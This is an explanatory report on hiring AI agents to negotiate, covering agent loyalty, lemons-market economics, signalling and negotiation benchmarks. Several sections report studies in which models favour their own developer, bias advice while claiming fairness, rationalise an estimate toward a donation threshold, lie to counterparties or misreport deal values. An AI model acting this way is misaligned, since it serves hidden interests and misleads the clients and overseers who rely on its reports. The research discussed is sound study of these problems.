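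That estimate assumes that a result about posted prices also holds for bargaining, which the flight experiments didn't test. It also covers only providers that steer the model with a prompt. Wu and colleagues note that a company could instead reward a model during training for favouring sponsors, or directly adjust its internal activity, and that a model might resist these methods less often.

### Experiments with the developer's own products

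*The Quiet Bundling* tested whether AI coding agents favour their own developer. The researchers gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 25 programming tasks that required a call to an AI model, and let each agent choose which company's model to use. Claude Code chose Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. The researchers then added invented benchmark figures that made the rival's product look better. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic in 88% of runs.

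They then ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, without the Claude Code scaffold. It chose Anthropic's software only 22% of the time, and 16% when the prompt described OpenAI's as better. In one recorded chain of reasoning, the model had cited a built-in file about working with Anthropic's tools as a reason to prefer them, though the file contained no instruction to do so.

The agents also tended to appoint their own models to positions of authority. In 30 invented scenarios, such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract, each agent had to choose a model for the role. Claude Code appointed Claude in 92% of runs even when the prompt recommended a competitor, compared with 7% for the same model without the scaffold.

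A client who tests only the underlying model could miss most of the bias in the product she hires. A scaffold can affect loyalty even if it contains no commercial instruction. Lehr and colleagues asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI systems. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 53% of its answers, close to chance. The figure rose to 94% when the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini.

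*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions closer to real advice than word associations are. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

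Betley and colleagues also found that a model can believe, or at least state, that it is being fair when it isn't. They asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, just under the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. A client who reads an agent's reasoning to check its loyalty could be falsely reassured in the same way.

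In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is close to the disloyalty a client fears from a negotiator that could get a good price but may not try to. The researchers caution that many of the biases were small and that they developed most of the tests on Claude, so the results can't fairly rank developers.

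Evidence that models favour their own developer when grading work is mixed. In *Value Leakage*, Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to answers labelled as GPT-4o's, even though the same model had written all of them. Codex showed the opposite preference on one of two datasets. *The Quiet Bundling* found no meaningful bias when agents graded code, and *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found an average shift of zero when researchers put an evaluator's own name on cybersecurity plans. A preference for the developer in one task is therefore weak evidence of the same preference in another.

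Models may also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models screening job applicants preferred résumés written by the same model, and that larger models did so more strongly. If this carried over to bargaining, a client's agent might go easier on a dealer whose agent ran on the same model, even if nobody had paid it to.

### Lying to the dealer on the client's behalf

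Suppose the food company's agent tells the dealer that a rival has offered the printer for $4,100, when no rival has. The agent is deceiving the dealer for the client's benefit. The lie may still harm the client, since the dealer could stop doing business with the company or take legal action, and she may also want to forbid such lies for moral reasons. But whether the agent is honest with other people is a separate question from whether it serves the client.

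A client who confuses skill with loyalty can misjudge an agent in either direction. An agent that never lies to a dealer may still be disloyal, for example by truthfully telling the dealer that its client would pay up to $5,000. Keeping that limit private deceives nobody. An agent that bluffs convincingly could also mislead its own client, but that ability alone doesn't show that it will.

Some agents will refuse to bluff because their developers trained them to be honest with everyone, so the client may get less of the surplus. But the provider can tell her about this limit before she signs, and it applies equally to every dealer, so she can treat it as part of what she is buying.

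### Whether loyalty is just another part of quality

A client might reasonably say that only the final gain matters. If she expects $400 from an agent, it doesn't matter to her whether the rest went to the dealer through clumsiness or favouritism. The formula above already combines skill and loyalty into one expected gain. The standard theory also allows them to be combined. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the term adverse selection to both kinds of hidden trait, "abilities or characteristics".

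The main reply is that the provider may profit from disloyalty. When a loyal but weak agent wins $300 less than a skilled one, the dealer keeps that money and the provider gets none of it. The provider would like to fix the weakness, because a better agent would attract more clients. When a skilled agent is disloyal, the dealer gains $450. If the dealer passes $150 of that to the provider, the provider profits from the disloyalty and could use some of the money to charge a lower fee than competitors whose agents are loyal.

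*An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece from The Capitol Forum, expects AI companies to resist a legal duty of loyalty, partly because the income they would lose may be too attractive to give up voluntarily. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* treats whom an agent represents as a separate question from whether the AI is aligned. LaCroix, by contrast, counts whom a system serves as one part of alignment but separates it from performance, since a system can perform almost perfectly and still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others.

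Wu and colleagues point out that a platform's survival often depends on its users' experience, so a platform that favors sponsors has to weigh the income from them against the customers it might lose. This pressure is weaker in delegated bargaining, because a client who paid $4,750 for a printer may never find out that she could have paid $4,300.

The reply also doesn't apply to every kind of disloyalty. A provider gains nothing from an agent that concedes out of politeness, and would fix the problem if it knew how. Loyalty is therefore much like any other aspect of quality for a provider with no commissions, advertisers or products of its own to promote. If the provider has any of these, the client should give less weight to its assurances about loyalty than to its claims about skill, because she can more easily detect false claims about skill.

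## Judging whether the market rewards good agents

If clients can recognise good agents and pay more for them, providers have a reason to build good agents, and even an inexperienced client can learn something from fees and popularity. If clients can't recognise good agents, a high fee is weak evidence of quality, and good agents may disappear from the market. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how this happens, with used cars as his main example. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) awarded him a share of the Nobel prize in economics, it called the paper probably the most important single contribution to its field.

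### How skilled providers leave

Suppose a market has only two kinds of delegate, with these invented values for each deal:

| | Skilled | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the client | $100 | $20 |
| Cost to the provider | $55 | $10 |
| Gain from trade | $45 | $10 |

Skilled and weak delegates are both worth supplying. If clients could tell them apart, they would pay between $55 and $100 for a skilled one and between $10 and $20 for a weak one.

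If clients can't tell them apart, every provider charges the same fee. When a share s of the delegates is skilled, the most a client will pay is

100s + 20(1 − s) = 20 + 80s.

A skilled provider covers its cost only if 20 + 80s is at least $55, so s must be at least 43.75%.

Suppose the market starts with 60 skilled providers and 40 weak ones, all handling the same number of deals, and clients pay the most they are willing to. Weak providers make far more profit than skilled ones, which attracts more weak providers:

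| Skilled providers | Weak providers | Fee | Skilled provider's profit | Weak provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | $68.00 | $13.00 | $58.00 |
| 60 | 60 | $60.00 | $5.00 | $50.00 |
| 60 | 80 | $54.29 | −$0.71 | $44.29 |
| 0 | 80 | $20.00 | none left | $10.00 |

In the third row, the skilled share has fallen to 43%, just below the threshold. Each skilled provider that leaves lowers the share and the fee further, so the rest leave too. Clients can then hire only weak agents, although they would pay more than $55 for a skilled one.

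With more than two grades, a market can collapse in stages. Suppose 20% of delegates are skilled, 20% are middling (worth $60 and costing $32) and 60% are weak. The average delegate is worth $44, so the skilled providers leave. That lowers the average to $30, so the middling providers, who could have covered their costs at $44, leave as well.

The spread of quality matters as well as the average. If 40% of delegates are skilled and 60% are weak, the average is $52 and the skilled providers leave. The average is also $52 if half the delegates are worth $62 and cost $34 and the other half are worth $42 and cost $22, but then everyone stays. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues more generally that average quality alone can't determine how fast a market deteriorates or where it stops. So a client should worry more about adverse selection when agents differ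 greatly in skill.

### What a signal has to cost

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied how good candidates can make themselves known. Employers in his model can't see how productive an applicant is, but they can see education, which is harder for less productive applicants to acquire. Education can then reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful.

Suppose clients pay $100 for an agent with a certain signal and $20 for one without it. The signal separates skilled providers from weak ones if it costs a weak provider at least $80 per deal and a skilled one at most $45. A weak provider would earn $80 more per deal by acquiring the signal, so a smaller cost wouldn't deter it. A skilled provider makes $45 before paying for the signal and will leave the market if the signal costs more than that.

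A boast on a website can't separate skilled providers from weak ones because it costs both nothing. A flat registration fee can't either, because it would have to be at least $80 per deal to deter weak providers and at most $45 for skilled ones to be willing to pay it. If clients trusted a badge that cost every provider $50 per deal, weak providers would gain $30 by buying it and skilled ones would lose $5, so only the weak ones would buy it.

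A difficult test can work better. Suppose an attempt costs $9,000, and a skilled agent passes nine times in ten while a weak one passes once in ten. If providers keep trying until they pass, the test costs a skilled provider $10,000 on average and a weak one $90,000. Over 1,000 deals, that is $10 and $90 per deal, which separates them. Over 10,000 deals, it is only $1 and $9, so a weak provider would also pay to pass. This is a serious problem with AI agents, because a provider can run the same agent in a huge number of deals. A penalty for each bad deal doesn't shrink as the number of deals grows.

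Some good agents may also have no signal because they don't need one. In *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020), some employers can judge applicants better than others. Some highly productive workers skip the costly signal, and the better-informed employers hire them at a profit. A large purchasing department might similarly recognise a skilled agent from its own records. For a less informed client, the lack of a signal is a worse sign, since expert buyers may already have hired the best of the agents who lack one.

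Lecture notes from MIT describe a "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. If providers can prove their quality for free, the best will do so. The next best will then do the same to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and so on down to the worst. Clients can therefore treat silence as a bad sign. But a provider may have no cheap way to prove that its agent bargains well, which makes silence about bargaining results less informative.

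### Registries where agents hire agents

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies Akerlof's model to public registries, directories where AI agents can find other agents and tools. Many registries use Anthropic's Model Context Protocol or Google's Agent2Agent. Under both protocols, an entry lists what an agent or tool can do and how to call it, but has no field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports its claimed abilities or when those claims expire. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical entries.

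Mittal proves that free, unverified claims can't separate good providers from bad ones. If one description earned more trust than another, every bad provider would copy it. He proposes attaching evidence to each entry, letting callers test agents with tasks whose answers they already know, and keeping a record of past results. Independent evaluators could also issue signed test results, known as attestations.

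He also gives a general condition for a signal to separate good providers from bad ones. Let g be what a bad provider gains by passing for a good one. The signal works if it costs a good provider no more than g and a bad one more than g. With the numbers above, g is $80, so the condition for the bad provider is essentially the same. The good provider could pay up to $80 rather than $45, because in this version of the model it has already paid for the good agent.

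Mittal's paper is conceptual and contains no measurements of a real registry. It includes a simulation in which half the providers start out good, and good agents succeed 92% of the time and bad ones 55%. When claims are free, the overall success rate falls to 55% within a few rounds. When faking quality costs 1.5 times what the provider gains from it, the rate stays near 92%. But Mittal chose these figures himself and the simulation uses no language model, so it illustrates his theory but doesn't test it.

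A client may depend on a registry without knowing it, because her delegate can hire other agents through it. If three agents in a chain each succeed 85% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 61% of the time.

### An experiment with lemons in the pool

In *When Life Gives You AI* (CHI 2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested how people choose when some of the AI systems on offer are bad. Their 330 online participants each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and a wrong one earned nothing.

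Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. Erlei and colleagues write in one sentence of the paper that lemons are wrong 15% of the time, but they calculate the payoffs using 15% accuracy.

The pool contained three, six or nine lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy in outside testing, which was about 90% for every good system and for a third of the lemons. Those lemons are like bad agents with impressive benchmark scores. A final group saw both accuracy and training data quality, which exposed every lemon. The researchers tested this full disclosure only with nine lemons, on 30 people, while each of the other six groups had 50.

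Participants saw a new pool after every decision, so they couldn't find one good system and keep using it. But they learned whether each answer was right, which gave them a chance to estimate how common lemons were.

Erlei and colleagues calculated how many coins an average participant could expect to gain or lose by delegating a decision instead of making it alone:

| Lemons in the pool | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
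|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | +4.5 | +8.79 | not tested |
| 6 of 10 | −3 | +3 | not tested |
| 9 of 10 | −8.25 | −4.875 | +12 |

These figures don't quite match the inputs given in the paper, which include a human accuracy of 55%. Recalculating them from those inputs changes some by up to 1.5 coins, but no gain becomes a loss or vice versa.

Participants who wanted to earn the most should therefore have delegated every decision in some groups and none in others, unless they were unusually good or bad at the tasks. What they did was less extreme:

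| Lemons in the pool | Information | Best policy for an average participant | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Names only or accuracy | Always delegate | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | Names only or accuracy | Delegate only if accuracy is shown | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | Names only or accuracy | Never delegate | 33% |
| 9 of 10 | Accuracy and data quality | Always delegate | 58% |

The first three rows combine two groups, because showing accuracy made no significant difference to how often people delegated. But it did help them pick better systems. With three lemons, participants who saw accuracy earned about 36 more coins over each set of ten decisions than those who saw only names. With six lemons they earned 24 more. With nine they earned 8 more, which was not a statistically significant difference.

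Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants found the accuracy labels harder to use as lemons became more common, but the labels also became less informative. Someone who picks only systems labeled high-accuracy gets a lemon one time in eight when the pool has three lemons, one time in three when it has six, and three times in four when it has nine.

The paper also describes the labels as strong enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, but its regression suggests they offset about two thirds of the loss. Compared with participants who faced three lemons without labels, those who faced six earned about 39 fewer coins per ten decisions without labels and about 14 fewer with them.

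Under full disclosure, participants could identify a good system every time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 of the roughly 810 coins they could have expected from always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI despite the information. A provider that proves its quality may therefore win fewer clients than the theory predicts.

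People also learned little from experience about how common lemons were. They overestimated the number when the pool had three lemons and underestimated it when the pool had six or nine, even though they got clear feedback after every decision. The owner of the food company doesn't get clear feedback after a negotiation, so she should find it even harder to learn how common weak negotiators are.

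The experiment can't show whether good providers would leave, because it had no real sellers and the cost of using an AI system was fixed. The stakes were also tiny, and a business choosing an agent for expensive purchases might study the information more carefully.

### How AI agents differ from used cars

AI developers openly sell strong and weak models under different names and at different prices. They have good reason to help customers tell the models apart, since otherwise few would pay extra for the stronger ones. The names are also informative, since Opus bargained better than Haiku in Project Deal, and GPT-5.2 bargained better than GPT-5-mini in Liang and Xu's experiment.

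A model's name, like the accuracy label in Erlei and colleagues' experiment, gives useful but incomplete information. It doesn't describe the scaffold that the provider adds or show whether the agent is loyal. When Liang and Xu compared developers, general capability predicted bargaining results poorly. A provider could also advertise one model while running another.

Unlike cars, AI agents also cost little to copy. Suppose $50 of the skilled provider's $55 cost covers development, spread over its expected deals, and only $5 covers running the agent. Once the provider has built the agent, it makes money on any deal that pays more than $5, so it will stay in the market even if the fee drops to $20. But it can't recover its development costs at that fee, so it may not build a better version, and the harm would appear later, when agents stop improving.

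Scale can also protect skilled providers. If the provider handled ten times as many deals, development would cost $5 per deal and its total cost per deal would fall to $10. It would then make a profit even if clients paid only what a weak agent is worth. A skilled agent can serve many clients at once, unlike a good used car, which can have only one buyer. But cheap copying also lets weak providers enter the market quickly, as in the table of unravelling above.

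Unlike Akerlof's car owners, providers of AI agents can cut quality instead of leaving the market. In the market with 60 skilled providers and 40 weak ones, the fee is $68. A skilled provider makes $13 per deal but would make $58 if it switched to a weak agent without clients noticing. One provider's switch barely affects the fee, so each has a reason to switch. If they all do, the fee falls to $20 and each makes $10 instead of $13. Mittal derives the same result for registries, where no provider will pay for reliability if clients can't recognise it.

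This means a skilled share above 43.75% doesn't make the market safe. Signals are also harder to sustain when skilled providers can switch to weak agents. A skilled provider that could make $10 by switching will pay at most $35 per deal for a signal, rather than $45.

In practice, providers may be less tempted to cut quality. Once a provider has built a skilled agent, switching to a worse one saves only the difference in running costs. If that difference is $3 per deal rather than $45, even a small risk of losing clients could outweigh the savings.

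The lemons model also assumes that sellers know their own quality, which AI providers may not. Mittal's proofs rely on the same assumption, although he worries most about agents that are confidently wrong about their own ability. If providers of skilled agents don't know this, they have no particular reason to leave the market before other providers do. Clients still get an unpredictable agent, but the market may not steadily get worse. Better testing would then help providers as well as clients learn how skilled an agent is.

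Disloyalty fits the lemons model better, at least when it comes from commissions, because the provider knows who pays it. Suppose two equally skilled agents each cost $55 to supply, but a dealer pays one agent's provider $30 per deal for favourable treatment. That provider can charge $40 and still make $15, while the loyal one would lose $15 at the same fee. If clients can't see the commission, competition on fees can drive out loyal providers even when skill is easy to observe.

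### What a client can look for

A client can first check whether better agents earn a premium. In the example, a skilled agent costs $45 more per deal to supply than a weak one, so its provider has a reason to keep supplying it only if it can charge at least $45 more. If providers with better bargaining results charge only $10 more, they would profit by cutting quality. A client can roughly estimate the extra cost by asking which model each service uses and looking up the developer's price.

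A price premium doesn't by itself show that the market rewards skill, because clients may be paying for a famous brand. The premium is better evidence if it changes with the agent's results, for example if a provider had to lower its fee or lost clients after its agent got worse. Satisfaction scores can't show that clients reward skill, since participants in Project Deal were about equally satisfied with the strong and weak models. A premium for skill also doesn't show that the market rewards loyalty.

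The other thing to check is whether buyers ever learn how well their agents did. Mittal gives a rough formula for what a provider loses in future business by passing off a weak agent as a good one:

expected loss = δ ÷ (1 − δ) × p × g,

where p is the chance of being caught in each period, g is the extra income from appearing skilled, and δ is how much the provider values income one period later compared with income now. If each deal is a period, g is $80 and δ is 0.99, a 1% chance of being caught makes the loss about $79, almost as much as the provider gains from one deal. At a 0.1% chance the loss is only about $8, and if clients never find out it is zero.

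Apart from repeat buyers, the clients most likely to find out are those who run several agents side by side or can see what other buyers paid. The agent's explanations may not help. Erlei and colleagues cite an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which people struggled to judge an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it, and explanations sometimes made this harder.

A small client can ask who else uses the service. If large firms with good purchasing records pay for the same agent and keep renewing, their choice is evidence that the agent is skilled, though weaker evidence if the provider runs a better version for its biggest customers. Their choice is less informative about loyalty, because a large firm may have negotiated a ban on commissions that doesn't protect other clients.

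If a client finds no sign that the market rewards good agents, she can still hire an agent, but she should be careful about the fee. With the values above, an agent is worth its fee only if the chance that it is skilled is at least (fee − 20) ÷ 80, which is 50% for a $60 fee and 12.5% for a $30 fee.

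## Reading negotiation benchmarks

A client can get a better estimate of an agent's skill from a negotiation benchmark, a standard set of bargaining tasks that researchers run on many AI models. Looking up a score is free, while running thousands of test negotiations would cost a small firm more than it could gain. But the client needs to know which score to use, because nearly all recent models close almost every deal they should, and a 99% deal rate is therefore little evidence that an agent bargains well.

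Two benchmarks from 2026, Stanford's TERMS-Bench and the Yale-led PieArena, measure how much of the surplus a model wins. Different developers' models win the most on each benchmark.

### How TERMS-Bench works

When two AI models bargain with each other, one may do well only because the other is weak. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, dealt with this by having every model bargain with the same computer program. For each negotiation, the program draws its price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Formulas then determine its offers and the odds that it accepts or walks away. GPT-5.2 puts these decisions into words but can't change them.

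The tested model plays the buyer or seller of a single item and knows only its own limit. The researchers know both limits, so they can calculate the surplus.

Each model plays 1,800 negotiations, 100 for every combination of three situations and six styles of counterpart. A profitable deal is possible in two of the situations, and in one of those the counterpart is in more of a hurry. In the third, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so the agent should leave without a deal. The styles differ in how strongly the counterpart reacts to the agent's recent offers and in whether its messages reveal its stance. Every model faces the same starting conditions, plays buyer and seller equally often, and makes the opening offer half the time.

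The main score is the model's average surplus share in the 1,200 negotiations where a deal is possible, with a failed negotiation counting as zero. It combines two other measures:

surplus share = deal rate × average share in completed deals.

Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% of the possible deals and kept 69.9% of the surplus in them, so its score is 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694. The researchers separately count deals that a model should have walked away from. They also count serious rule violations, such as offering or accepting a price beyond the model's own limit.

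| Model | Deal rate | Surplus share | Negotiations with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.660 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.601 | 1.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.06% |
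| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0% |
| Simple rule, no AI | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0% |

Doubao had the highest deal rate of the 13 models but the second-lowest surplus share, above only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The simple rule matched Doubao's deal rate by giving up 30% of its remaining room in every offer. An agent can close more deals by conceding more, so the deal rate alone is a poor basis for choosing one.

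Walking away doesn't distinguish these models either, since 12 of the 13 refused every impossible deal and Qwen3.6-Plus accepted only one of 600. The violations are more useful. GLM-5.1 has the second-highest surplus share, but at its violation rate, a firm making 5,000 deals would see about 67 violations. The true number would probably be lower, because a third of the test deals are impossible and GLM-5.1 tended to breach its limit in those.

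Each surplus share has a margin of error of about 0.015. GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 rank seventh to tenth, but their scores all lie between 0.597 and 0.606, so the client should treat them as tied.

### Turning a score into money

The label printer in the earlier example had a surplus of $1,000 and a maximum price of $5,000. An agent that wins 0.694 of the surplus would pay $4,306, and one that wins 0.522 would pay $4,478. The difference is $172, or about 4% of the price. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 differ by $5, well within the margin of error.

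A client should give more weight to the difference between agents' scores than to the scores themselves. Two agents that each score 0.694 can't both win 69% of the surplus when they bargain with each other, and a real dealer may concede less readily than the program does.

Surplus share also doesn't measure the cost of bargaining. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, agents acted as merchants who made a series of deals with limited cash and paid a fee for every round of talks. GPT-5.5 never went bankrupt and finished with at least $380 on average. Grok 4.20, with almost the same surplus share, averaged $110 and went bankrupt in one of its four sessions. Four sessions are too few to show that Grok 4.20 is a worse merchant, but a client that makes many small deals has reason to check how many rounds an agent takes as well as what price it gets.

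The researchers then replaced their invented price ranges with ones based on the price history of 831 Amazon products. The ranking of eleven models stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship). Stronger models tended to do better than before and weaker ones worse. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the invented prices, but much weaker evidence about negotiations with real dealers, because the counterpart was still the same program.

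Another experiment tested whether information about the counterpart would help. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the counterpart's possible limits, levels of urgency and stances closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-ideal strategy. Telling it the counterpart's actual traits closed the whole gap, but GPT-4o-mini gained little even when told those traits. So market research that only narrows the range of a dealer's likely minimum may help less than a client hopes, and it's unlikely to make up for a weak agent.

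### How PieArena works

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) has models bargain with one another over cases adapted from MBA courses. In one, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job. In another, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate seven terms of a job offer, including salary, start date and location. In the third, an inventor licenses a product to a firm that needs regulatory approval to sell it profitably. The firm thinks approval is unlikely and the inventor is more optimistic, so both can gain by agreeing on a smaller payment now and a larger bonus if approval comes.

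In each case, 13 models each negotiated with the other 12 six times in each role, for a total of 144 negotiations per model. The two sides had up to six rounds of messages to reach a deal.

The researchers started with 326 models and tested the 232 that responded reliably. In the test, a buyer and seller negotiated the sale of a site but had incompatible requirements for its future use, so no price could produce an acceptable deal. Only 149 models walked away in all six attempts. Models did much better in TERMS-Bench, where nearly all of them were leading models and could recognize an impossible deal by comparing prices. A client whose provider uses an obscure model should therefore check that the model can walk away from an impossible deal.

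To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues estimated a skill number θ for each. Model A's expected share of the surplus against model B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)),

so equally skilled models each expect 50%. The calculation also adjusts for who speaks first and who plays which role. The adjustments matter because, between equally skilled models, one side of the contractor case won about 62% of the surplus. A model that played that side more often would have looked better than it was.

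When the models bargained only over price, GPT-5 had a θ of 0.46 and Claude Opus 4.5 had −0.32. If the two met over a $1,000 surplus, GPT-5 would win $685 on average and Claude $315. But a client choosing between them should compare how they do against the same dealer. Against a dealer using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a θ of zero, GPT-5 would win about $613 and Claude $421. The choice is worth $192 to the client, about half of the $370 gap when the two models face each other.

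The client also has to allow for failed negotiations, because PieArena defines the surplus share only for deals that create a surplus. In the two cases with several issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fifth and GPT-5.2 eighth, but Gemini closed 80.6% of those negotiations and GPT-5.2 closed 97.6%. Multiplying each model's average share by its deal rate, as TERMS-Bench does, puts GPT-5.2 ahead, with about 49% to Gemini's 38%.

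GPT-5 also bargained with business-school students who had just taken a negotiation course. In 68 completed sales of a small property, it won 60.3% of the surplus, but it always played the buyer, so part of its advantage may have come from the role. In 40 job-offer negotiations with balanced roles, the students won 53.8%, which wasn't significantly different from an even split. At least in these cases, a client who replaces a trained but inexperienced negotiator with an agent as good as GPT-5 has little reason to expect a worse split.

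### Lies and arithmetic

PieArena's lie rate is the average number of materially false factual claims per message, as counted by an AI judge with access to the true facts of the case. The rate was about 0.40 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.34 for GPT-5.2, 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.11 for Grok 4. For some models, it was much higher when price was the only issue. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 0.06 when negotiating several issues and 0.47 when negotiating only price, possibly because negotiators can say little about a price beyond unverifiable claims about costs and rival quotes.

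In multi-issue deals, one extra lie per message was associated with about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 differ by 0.29 lies per message, which corresponds to less than one percentage point, or about $9 on a $1,000 surplus. This is a correlation, so the lies may not have caused the gain. A client who cares about her relationship with a dealer shouldn't choose an agent that lies often for so little money.

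The models also had to calculate what each multi-issue deal was worth to their own side. GPT-5.2 was always right. Grok 3 ranked third on those cases but was right only 15.3% of the time. An agent can evidently bargain well and still misreport the result, which is another reason to use an automatic profit check.

### Why the two rankings disagree

No model appears in both benchmarks, but four developers have closely related models in each. The PieArena ranks below are for models without extra scaffolding:

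| Developer | Model in TERMS-Bench | Rank out of 13 | Model in PieArena | Rank on price alone | Rank on several issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 9 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 11 | GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 |

TERMS-Bench covers only price, so its order should resemble PieArena's order on price alone. For these four developers, it's almost the reverse.

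Part of the reason may be that the models themselves differ. A single update can change a model's bargaining a lot. For example, OpenAI's score on TERMS-Bench rose from 0.531 with GPT-5.4 to 0.606 with GPT-5.5. The settings also differed. Zhang and colleagues ran models at the highest available reasoning effort, while Zhu and colleagues used default settings, which may have suited some models better than others.

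The counterpart in TERMS-Bench is a program that responds to the agent's offers, so a persuasive story about a rival quote gains the agent little. PieArena uses a language model as the counterpart, which such a story might influence. PieArena's price ranking also depends on a single case with fixed limits, so it is more sensitive to how a model happens to handle that case.

The published results aren't enough to tell which of these explanations matters most. That would require running the same models at the same settings in both benchmarks. Until then, the client should give more weight to the test that is more like her own purchases. For a complex supply contract, that is PieArena's multi-issue ranking. If she mostly haggles over price with other firms' AI agents, the contractor case is closer in form to her negotiations than TERMS-Bench is, but it is only one case.

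### The model in the test and the agent on sale

Both benchmarks test a model in the researchers' own simple scaffold, but a client buys a model in the provider's scaffold. PieArena shows how much the scaffold can matter. Zhu and colleagues repeated the contest with a scaffold that made each model keep private notes on what the other side seemed to want, then plan its next move before writing a message.

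With this scaffold, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th to 7th on the multi-issue cases, and its average surplus share rose from 42% to 53%. But on the price-only cases it stayed in last place and fell further behind. Over all the cases, it rose only from 13th to 12th.

Every model got the scaffold, so a model could fall in rank just because others improved more. GPT-5.2 fell from third to ninth overall. The scaffold also affected behaviour that ranks don't show. GPT-4.1's lie rate rose from 0.33 to 0.46, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated the value of its own deals correctly 57% of the time, down from 80%, perhaps because it had more text to keep track of.

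A provider's agent could therefore perform better or worse than its model did in the benchmark. A provider may also use less reasoning effort than the researchers did, since extra reasoning costs money. Even the model's name may not identify which version the researchers tested. Five of PieArena's 13 models had names that don't refer to a fixed version, so the developer could update the model without changing its name.

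The code that reads a model's answers can also affect its score. In PieArena, Claude Opus 4.5 gave its final answer in exactly the required format only 68% of the time. When it failed, it had often added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. PieArena reports formatting separately, but a careless benchmark could count such an answer as a failed deal. After correcting errors in the code that detected agreements, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that one model had reached agreement in about 97% of unstructured negotiations. The uncorrected results had made the benefit of a more structured procedure look much larger than it was.

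A client should ask the provider for a score for the complete agent, tested with the same model version, scaffold and reasoning effort that she will get. If the provider has only a score for the model, the client can use it to decide which agents to include in her own trials.

### Choosing the best score to publish

A provider might test ten versions of its agent and advertise only the best result. Suppose all ten are equally skilled, and each score contains independent random error with standard deviation σ. The highest score will then exceed the agents' true skill by about 1.5σ on average:

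| Versions tested | Average overstatement by the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

In TERMS-Bench, the margin of error is roughly twice σ, so σ is about 0.008. Picking the best of ten versions would overstate the score by about 0.012, or $12 on a $1,000 surplus. If the provider measured surplus share in only 100 negotiations, σ would be about 0.027 and the overstatement about $41. The overstatement would be smaller if all ten versions played the same negotiations, because they would share some of their luck.

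Testing ten versions and selling the best is sensible, but the provider needs to test the winner again on new negotiations and publish that second score, which the earlier selection can't inflate.

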